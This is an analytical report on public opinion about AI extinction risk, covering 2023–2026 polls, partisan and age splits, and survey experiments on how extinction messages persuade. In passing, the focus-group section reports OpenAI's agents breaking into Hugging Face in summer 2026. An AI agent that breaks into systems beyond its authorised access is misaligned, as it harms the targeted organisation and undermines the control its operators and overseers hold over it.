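The share of people who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the following August. That accounts for nearly all of the rise in Pew's series. The pause letter and the extinction statement also came out in those months, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise was due to them and how much to ChatGPT. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* came out too late to have caused it. The share has hardly moved since August 2023, although the essays had reached millions of people by 2025.

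The share in Gallup's series fell past 35% between 2023 and 2025, then rose past it between 2025 and 2026. This is hard to reconcile with any model in which an idea simply spreads. In the Bass model, the share of adopters can only rise. If people also drop out at a constant rate, the share can fall, but its direction still depends only on its current level, so it couldn't fall through 35% at one time and rise through it at another. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with only 1,000 people in each survey, a change of more than about four points would be unusual. Something outside the model must have changed, such as the news, the products or the strength of a rival view.

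Gallup's question also measures how people weigh AI's good against its harm, not whether they have adopted a particular belief. Respondents can say that AI does equal amounts of each, so someone who finds a chatbot useful can move from "more harm" to "equal amounts" without becoming any less worried about where AI is heading.

Concern about extinction may have dipped as well. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the "possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 46% were concerned, with 19% answering "very" and 27% "somewhat". When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, 43% were concerned. In late 2024, the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults with nearly identical wording, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* If a different company ran that survey,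 some of the drop could come from differences in method. Still, the pattern matches Gallup's, with alarm in 2023 and then a decline.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the 2026 figures by ideology. Even if each survey included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points, so the 19-point rise among liberals since 2023 is almost certainly real. The one-point fall among conservatives is too small to distinguish from no change. Comparing only 2023 with 2026 leaves out any changes in between. If liberals shared in the 2024 decline, their worry later rose by more than 19 points.

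### Polls from the autumn of 2026

Five polls between September and November included questions about the gravest risks. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers Politico's poll. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey of voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, and Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) covers a poll sponsored by the Russian popular-science site Naked Science. The other two are in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

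| Sponsor | Dates and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico (pollster: Public First) | 13–15 September, 2,064 US adults online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News (pollster: YouGov) | 16–18 September, 2,051 US adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |
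| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September, US adults | Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Bryson Gillette | End of September, 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Naked Science (pollster: Russian Field) | 3–6 November, 1,800 Russian adults online | Whether fears that AI could escape human control are justified or exaggerated | 18% definitely justified, 41% rather justified |

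The four American polls all date from the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay, so they may have measured a temporary peak in concern. None shows a trend on these questions. On a related question, Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The summer's incidents therefore don't seem to have changed how people expected AI to affect their own lives.

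The three highest-risk answers in Politico's survey add up to 63%, which The Express Tribune rounds up to "about two-thirds". That total includes the 26% who chose "moderate"; the other 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty. The 17% who chose "almost certain" is a remarkable share if they meant it literally, but people can click the strongest answer in an online survey to express a general dislike of AI.

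According to Mousicos, a Bryson Gillette survey described superintelligent AI to voters as a system that would outdo people at almost any task, such as science, strategy and persuasion. This description is close to what researchers mean and avoids confusion with President Trump's broader use of the word. 61% of respondents thought people would keep little or no control over such a system, though some may never have considered the question before taking the survey. Bryson Gillette also sells communications advice, so it has some interest in showing clients that an issue matters to voters, but its results are in line with the other polls.

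The Russian question was whether fears that further development of AI could escape human control were "rather justified" or "rather exaggerated". Komsomolskaya Pravda reported that more than 60% called them justified, but the two answers it gives, 18% and 41%, add up to 59%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the unrounded figures would still total less than 60%. The fears were exaggerated according to 31%, and 10% didn't know. The figure isn't comparable with Politico's because the question was about losing control, a step short of extinction.

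Support for pausing or slowing AI development depends heavily on the options a poll offers. When Politico offered two, 48% said development should pause because AI is "good enough" and 31% said it should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen slower progress if Politico had offered it.

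Measures milder than a halt had more support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A politician can therefore say with some confidence that most people support regulation, but with much less confidence that most support a halt.

### From agreeing to thinking of it unprompted

The share of Americans who appear worried about AI falls steadily as the question gives them less help.

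| What people had to do | When | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Say they were concerned that AI would end the human race | April 2023 | 46% |
| Choose AI as one of up to three likely causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% |
| Choose AI as the single most likely cause | April 2023 | 4% |
| Name the country's most important problem, with no list | October 2026 | 1% (all technology) |

The first and third rows are only eleven days apart, so a change in opinion can't account for much of the gap. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, partly to replicate YouGov's poll. AI came last among the five specific threats in its question about the most likely cause of extinction. The two results are compatible, because a person can worry about all five threats and still consider AI the least likely to cause extinction.

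"How concerned are you about the possibility" is also an ambiguous question. Two people who both put the risk of extinction at one in a hundred might answer differently, one saying "very" because extinction would be terrible and the other "not very" because the risk sounds small. So the 46% who were concerned in 2023 can't be taken as the share who believed that AI would end humanity.

Asking about likelihood removes this ambiguity, but respondents still agree readily. In YouGov's survey of nine possible causes of extinction, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. This supports the 46% less than it appears to, because 25% thought the same of an alien invasion and 62% of an act of God. When YouGov instead asked people in August 2025 to pick up to three causes, 16% picked AI and 2% picked aliens.

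That survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), polled 1,128 adult citizens between 14 and 16 August, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change at 34%, a pandemic at 26% and an asteroid at 22%. AI, at 16%, was within the margin of error of volcanoes and tsunamis and only slightly ahead of a religious apocalypse. These rankings of the danger are weak evidence of how much anyone thinks about it from day to day.

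People's answers also depend on the time frame. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. A much larger share, 67%, thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Much of the public had accepted that machines would overtake us, but not that catastrophe would soon follow. Those estimates are more than three years old, and a poll that asked separately about each of the five links in the narrative would now be far more informative than another question about extinction.

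### What Americans name first

Gallup measures salience by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports that in September 2026, 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. In both September and October, 1% named "Advancement of computers/technology."

Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, a week before Coxon resigned, so its October poll was the first conducted entirely after the September warnings. Politico found that 17% of respondents considered it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, yet weeks later hardly anyone named technology of any kind as the country's main problem. Politico's question gave no time frame, so people may have been thinking of a disaster long after their own lifetimes.

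Gallup has no separate row for AI, so the 1% may include people who complained about smartphones or social media. It may also miss people who said that AI was taking jobs, since they might be counted under unemployment, which was also at 1% in September. In a survey of about 1,000 people, 1% is around ten respondents, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The row was at 1% in April, below 0.5% from May to July, and at 1% again in August. Gallup (2026) similarly shows the row reaching 1% only once in the first seven months of the year. The apparent rise after the July attack on Hugging Face could be due to a handful of respondents.

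Questions that list issues have a different weakness, because they can measure concern about AI only if the pollster thinks to include it. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) tracks the share of Americans who consider each of 13 national problems "very big", and AI is not one of the 13. In April 2026, 74% said this about the role of money in politics and 73% about the affordability of health care. AI might well have scored 40% or more if Pew had included it, since people can call any number of problems very big. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities for the congressional elections.

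In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. 6% included AI or data centres, compared with 93% who included inflation. A legislator whose staff think this way has little electoral reason to give time to AI, however many voters agree that it might kill everyone.

But salience can rise quickly. In a conversation published by the American magazine The Argument, its political data director compared AI to the end of the constitutional right to abortion. Polls showed that ending the right would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court ended it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI salient. The comparison has limits, because the court's decision immediately changed what millions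 of women could do, while the attack on Hugging Face changed nothing in most people's lives.

### Who moved

Three years ago, fear of extinction from AI did not clearly divide Americans along political lines. By September 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on most measures. The size of the gap depends on the question and on whether the pollster groups people by ideology, party or past vote.

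| Measure | Liberals, Democrats or Harris voters | Conservatives, Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Choose AI among three causes of extinction, August 2025 | 12% | 18% | −6 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| See at least a moderate risk of destruction, September 2026 | 70% | 60% | +10 |
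| Call AI's risks "very serious", September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |

The second row doesn't show that Republicans were more afraid of AI than Democrats in 2025, because respondents could choose no more than three causes. Climate change was the choice of 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans, and Democrats were also almost twice as likely to choose a pandemic. Some Democrats may have left AI out only because they had already chosen three other causes.

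The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. The 24-point gap probably isn't over extinction alone, because "AI risks" could include lost jobs and environmental damage, on which the parties also differ. Politico asked about the destruction of humanity and found a smaller gap. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the answers to Politico's question by 2024 vote. Among both Harris and Trump voters, 17% considered destruction almost certain. Most of the difference was in the next answer, "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

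A natural explanation is that people follow their party's leaders. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax on 14 September, and the main bill to ban superintelligence came from Bernie Sanders and a Democrat. Trump's remark probably can't explain Politico's results, because the interviews began the day before it and ended the day after. His close relations with AI companies go back much further and could have made liberals suspicious of the technology. Another possibility is that different people now call themselves liberal. YouGov interviews a new sample each time, so the figure would rise if worried people started calling themselves liberal, even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

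Other studies have found little or no partisan divide. Clearer Thinking, a research group, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that its statistical model explained only 8% of the differences between people. CBS News also reported that views did not closely follow party or age. These findings can be reconciled with YouGov's 17-point gap, because a gap of that size leaves most disagreement about AI among people on the same side of politics. If 61% of one group and 44% of another group of equal size are concerned, group membership explains only about 3% of the variation in concern.

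Voters also don't see the parties as having fixed positions on AI. In a July survey, 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy (Pew Research Center, 2026). Either party could still take up the issue, or the divide between them could reverse.

The relationship between age and concern about AI differs between countries. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 21% of Americans under 30 chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. In Russia, older people were more worried about losing control of AI: 68% of those over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. YouGov limited people to three dangers and the Russian question didn't, so the difference between the countries may partly reflect the wording.

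Political views seem to affect attitudes to AI in Britain in the same direction as in the United States. NatCen (2025), a report from the British Social Attitudes survey, found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think the benefits of various uses of AI outweighed the drawbacks. The September warnings also made news in Britain, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* tracked the response. Pollsters have not yet asked people in Britain, Russia and the United States the same question at the same time, so ranking the three countries by how worried they are would be guesswork.

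Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In the early YouGov survey of extinction threats, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. These results count against the idea that the fear comes mainly from people who have never used AI tools. They don't show that using the tools makes people more afraid, because frequent users may be younger or follow technology news.

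### Extinction, jobs, data centres and distrust

Critics of the AI risk movement sometimes argue that the public is really worried about something else. Many people do worry about work, but fewer fear for their own jobs. In the August 2025 YouGov survey, 62% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, but only 22% of people with a job were worried about its effect on their own. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

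In late 2024, 36% of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, while at most 28% said they were concerned about losing their jobs or working hours to it (72% were not concerned). This suggests that people's concern about extinction is not just concern about their own jobs. But people may know quite well whether their job is at risk and have only a vague impression of whether humanity is. They can say they are concerned about extinction without expecting it to affect their plans.

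Opposition to data centres is stronger than concern about extinction. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them, including 48% of Americans who were strongly opposed. If Gallup asked about extinction, it probably wouldn't find nearly half the country at the extreme end of the scale. People who live near a proposed site can point to its effects on water and electricity bills, which also gives local politicians a reason to act. An Associated Press poll, covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, found that about 60% supported limits on new data centres, regardless of party.

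The same poll found that about two-thirds of Democrats were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Democrats' worry about AI grew on more than one issue at around the same time, which suggests that some of the rise in liberal concern about extinction comes from a general turn against AI rather than from the arguments in the essays.

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* takes the opposite view, that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are two distinct kinds of hostility to AI. National totals can't settle the question because they don't show how many people hold both opinions. Suppose one survey finds that 63% of people see a moderate risk of extinction and 70% oppose a local data centre. About 44% would hold both opinions if the two were unrelated, but the same totals are consistent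 with any share from 33% to 63%. Finding the real share requires knowing how each person answered both questions.

Even fear of extinction mixes two worries. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose the humans while 33% chose the agents. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not consider autonomous AI the greater danger. The original narrative ends with people losing control of AI, but much of the public seems to be more afraid of what people will do with AI while they still control it. A campaign to ban superintelligence can get signatures from both groups, but a law against weapons made with AI might satisfy the larger one.

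Distrust of AI companies could make people more or less worried about AI risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Someone who distrusts them might conclude that they are reckless enough to build something dangerous, or that their warnings are advertising. Politico found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

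CBS News found that people who expected AI to eliminate jobs were also more pessimistic about it in general. A single underlying attitude could explain most of the answers, or fear about jobs could make people more receptive to other warnings. Surveying the same people every few months could distinguish the two explanations by showing which worry came first. It could also show whether the liberals who became worried about extinction after 2023 had already turned against AI for other reasons.

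## What happens to people who are shown the argument

A rise in worry about AI between two polls doesn't show that an argument about AI risk caused it. Liberals, for example, may have become more worried because they read *AI 2027*, because they distrust AI companies, or because a chatbot alarmed them. Asking people what they have read or watched doesn't solve the problem. If 60% of the people who watched a film about AI are worried, compared with 40% of everyone else, the film may have persuaded them, or worried people may have been more likely to watch it.

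Survey experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who sees the message. Researchers show it to one group, show a control group nothing or something neutral, and then ask both groups the same questions. Because only chance decided who went where, the groups should be alike on average in their politics, reading habits and everything else. The estimate is then a subtraction:

effect = average answer of those who saw the message − average answer of the control group

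Chance can still make the groups differ, but less so as they get larger.

### Five headlines about extinction

The most thorough test of how people respond to the extinction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It describes three experiments with 10,800 participants from the survey platform Prolific. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

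Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

The article focuses on three outcomes. "Capability" is how likely people think it is that AI will cause a problem or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" is how likely they think the problem is within ten years, and "impact" is how significant they think it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

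| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
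| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects existed, 69 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce three or four false positives on average, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

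The headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a respectable effect for a minute or so of reading. This was the clearest result, but the question behind it was also the vaguest. Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that asking about capability combines how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. People also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate ones. Taken literally, that is a strange judgment, since existential risks include human extinction, and many people may have been giving a general impression of seriousness.

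### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial made the common argument that attention to extinction comes at the expense of harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. If headlines about extinction had this effect, people who had just read them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

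The ratings mostly did not fall. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. Study 3 measured impact again and found a small rise. Its unadjusted P of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as Study 2's but compatible with a slight one. People in all the groups still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

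This is good evidence against the claim that frightening people about extinction makes them care much less about bias or lost jobs. But the charge is also about institutions, which have limited time and money. A reader can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with time for ten hearings has to drop one subject to add another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the charge into premises, including that talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of present AI. It finds the charge largely unsupported, because attention to present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. That is weaker evidence than an experiment, since present harms might have received even more attention without that talk.

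Some advocates have overstated the headline study's finding. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, also limits the finding to individuals and leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

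Up to October 2024, existential risk appeared in only about 7% of news articles about AI risk, so it could have displaced only a limited amount of coverage of present harms. The effect on legislatures is harder to judge. A group such as ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers one at a time, could test for distraction by choosing at random which offices to brief first and then counting what each office does about present harms. If the offices still waiting for a briefing did more, that would be evidence of distraction in legislatures, where critics say it matters.

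### Articles, videos and a book talk

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of these risks, has tested whole articles and videos. Its first round, in late 2022, had 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50. Participants gave their views, read or watched their group's one item, and answered again. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

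The second round, in April 2023, tested seven items on 350 Americans. The Observatory asked people to list three events that could cause extinction, and counted the share who added AI or moved it up the list after seeing an item. The share was highest for The Economist's item, at 52%. It was 48% each for CNN, CNBC and an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and about 30% for two Fox News items. Yudkowsky's article produced the largest rise in the estimated probability of extinction, 11 percentage points. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

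These effects look much larger than the Zurich ones, partly because an article can say more than five headlines. The design also inflates them:

- There was no control group. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and then meets the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear.
- The scoring ignored movement in the other direction. If 20% of people moved AI up their list at random and 20% moved it down, the Observatory would report that awareness had increased for 20%.
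- With 50 people per item, a result of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of the ranking could be chance.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more, since fewer participants trusted Fox News. But the items also differed in content. One Fox item, a video about the White House's response to concerns about AI, may have contained less of the argument. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

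Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of *AI 2027*, the films about it or the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a science book talk at Harvard that March. Its before-and-after design has the same weakness as the Observatory's, and its audience had chosen to come, which makes the results harder to interpret.

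### Experts and dates

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in a small randomised experiment. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four passages: the Aschenbrenner extract, an extract from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

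Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups that small gives a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points on a five-point scale, more than twice the effect of the Zurich headlines, so the experiment can't show that experts are unmoved by the essay. Their comments are more informative. One expert objected to the reasoning about orders of magnitude over so many years, and compared it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's old extrapolations from computer chips to human intelligence. Russell's extract got the best ratings for plausibility.

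Field also found that experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. This may be true, but as with the film and its viewers, the worry may have come first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about controlling it.

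UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment on 2,440 American adults by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told randomly chosen participants that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Earlier dates generally did not increase worry about losing jobs, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change what people wanted the government to do.

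According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. With about 610 people per group, the experiment could have missed a shift in policy support of up to five or six percentage points. It was also about jobs, and a date for extinction might affect people differently. Still, it doesn't support the idea that "2027" in a title makes readers demand regulation, though the year may have affected how many people read the piece.

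### Which version persuades?

Campaigners have run their own tests to choose between messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest. Those about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

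The study compared messages with one another, so it can't show that messages about extinction don't work. Suppose a message about jobs makes 5% more people willing to contact a politician, one about children 4% and one about extinction 3%. The extinction message would lose every comparison even though it works. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence could ruin a theme's result. This nearly happened to mental health because of a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Most of the research team work for advocacy groups, but that makes the result slightly more credible, because many people who worry about extinction would have preferred a different result.

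Asking people which message would make them act doesn't show whether they do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Its outcomes included signatures on real Change.org petitions, which, unlike ratings, a campaign can use.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people recorded their reactions while listening to a script. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which fairly convinced liberals but not conservatives. By the August sessions, Engagious had replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face that summer, which created an unplanned comparison. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophic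 risks no longer struck them as implausible.

Engagious didn't assign the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. The August groups may also have been more receptive. A cheap and proper test would randomly give half a sample the executives' warnings and the other half the break-in, on the same day. If the July result held up, it would mean that hearing about an incident can persuade some people when warnings from famous names can't.

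The July groups supported all six policies Engagious described, such as incident reporting and an off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Menon and Zhang found that concern rose but support for policy did not. A campaign for moderate rules may therefore gain little by first convincing people of the extinction risk, although the case for banning superintelligence is harder to make without doing so.

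### From a laboratory effect to a population

A message's effect on public opinion can be estimated by multiplying the share of the population it reaches by the share of those people whose opinion it changes and the share of those changes that last. The Existential Risk Observatory reasoned this way about two articles it placed in Dutch newspapers in 2021. The newspapers claimed 1.2 million readers, about 12% of Dutch people aged 20 to 65. The Observatory cited research that an opinion piece changes the opinion of 15–20% of its readers, and that about half of those changes last. These figures imply a lasting change in about 1% of the age group, but only if everyone who reads the newspapers reads the articles.

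The table applies the same method to the 80,000 Hours film about *AI 2027*, which had 8.9 million views. The size of the American audience and the three percentages in the second column are assumptions. The share who change, 48%, comes from the Observatory's test of Yudkowsky's article and is generous.

| Step | Assumption | People | Share of 270 million US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the film | One American adult per three views | 3,000,000 | 1.1% |
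| Watch enough to follow the argument | 30% | 900,000 | 0.33% |
| Change their view | 48% | 432,000 | 0.16% |
| Still hold the new view months later | 50% | 216,000 | 0.08% |

Although the film affected nearly half its audience, the lasting effect reaches fewer than one American adult in a thousand. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of three points, so it could not detect a change that small. If a control group showed that the film changes only 10% of those who follow it, the lasting total would be 45,000 people. Opinion would then move by 1.5 points even if every adult in the country started the film.

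The calculation leaves out people who hear the argument from a viewer, and it gives every viewer equal weight, although a senator might have more influence than most. It also leaves out the effect of repetition. If the threshold models are right, a film may have little effect alone but much more in a month when the subject is widely covered in the news.

The share of the Observatory's participants who listed AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any item rose from 6.9% in the December 2022 round to 12.3% in the April 2023 round. This is a rise of 78%, which the Observatory reports as 178%. If the sample were representative, the rise would correspond to about 15 million American adults, nearly 70 times the film's lasting effect in the table. The Observatory thinks the release of ChatGPT and the coverage that followed may be responsible. Its more recent surveys, reported in *34%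 of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, put awareness at about a third of Americans. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the summer's incidents caused the latest rise.

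## Schools and universities

Most experiments on AI risk messages test the effect of a few minutes of reading or viewing. Schools and universities can teach the subject for weeks, to students who also discuss it with each other, and in threshold models this kind of repeated exposure persuades people. But a course reaches far fewer people than a popular video, and a teacher with only two lessons for the subject has to leave out most of the argument.

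### A debate topic about AGI

In March and April 2025, high-school students across the United States debated the resolution "The development of Artificial General Intelligence is immoral". It was the official topic for Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format that is more about values than policy details.

According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Topics*, a committee assigns two candidate resolutions to each two-month period every summer, and the association publishes the year's list in June. Student members and one coach per school vote between the two candidates a week before the association announces each topic. On that schedule, the AGI resolution was public by June 2024, about nine months before anyone debated it. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, so it is an unlikely source unless the committee worked very quickly. *AI 2027* can't have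 been the source, because it came out on 3 April 2025, when students had already been debating the topic for a month.

For the 2026 national tournament, 776 coaches and 2,683 students voted on the Lincoln-Douglas topic, and the winning topic got 59% of the coaches' votes and 55% of the students'. If turnout was similar in the vote that selected the AGI topic, a few thousand people chose it for everyone else. Those who voted for it weren't necessarily worried about AGI. One student who voted for it, and who later commentated on a final, had argued both sides and much preferred defending the development of AGI.

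The association has more than 100,000 student and coach members, but Lincoln-Douglas is only one of its events. If 20,000 students argued the AGI topic, they would make up about one in 850 American high-school students. That is a small audience, but each of them would have spent up to two months looking for the best arguments on both sides.

Ideastream Public Media's *2025 High School Debate Championship* (2025) is a broadcast of a district final in Cleveland on 14 March 2025, in which two students debated AGI. The moderator introduced AGI as a topic that could shape the future of humanity, then said that an AI tool had written his introduction. The affirmative side argued that AGI would widen the gap between rich and poor, give companies new ways to mistreat workers, and leave people without purpose by making their work obsolete. The negative side, which the judges chose as the winner, argued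 that people have always feared new technology and that AGI could help to stop misinformation. Neither student mentioned extinction, an AI takeover or a date for AGI.

She came close to the subject of losing control when she said that developers program AGI at first, but that it then becomes autonomous and so could resist the algorithms that spread false stories on social media. She presented this autonomy as a benefit, but in the AI risk narrative, a system that can resist its programming is the danger. Her opponent replied that AGI would absorb the biases in whatever data people fed it, and didn't ask what else an autonomous system might resist.

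The students also relied on three definitions of AGI between them, one from IBM, one from OpenAI and one that required "autonomous self-control". The affirmative dismissed some of his opponent's evidence because it came from Amazon, which wants to sell AI. Critics of the AI companies make the same objection to the companies' warnings about extinction.

A single round can't represent the thousands that took place. This one had a general audience, whereas debaters at national tournaments often argue that a policy leads to extinction, whatever the topic. Many of those debaters post their cases on openCaselist, a public website. A researcher could count how many cases from those two months used extinction arguments, and how many cited *AI 2027* once it was available, although the sample would lean towards schools that can afford to travel. The researcher couldn't tell from the cases what the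 students believed, because debaters have to argue both sides. The Cleveland finalists, for example, had debated each other a week earlier with the sides reversed.

AI is still a rare subject in Lincoln-Douglas debate. Three of the 88 regular topics from the 2004–05 season to 2025–26 were about AI or algorithms: predictive policing in 2020, autonomous weapons in 2021 and AGI in 2025. The options for 2026–27 include the use of AI in offensive military operations and, in the association's two-person Public Forum format, a moratorium on building very large data centres. None of the options mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

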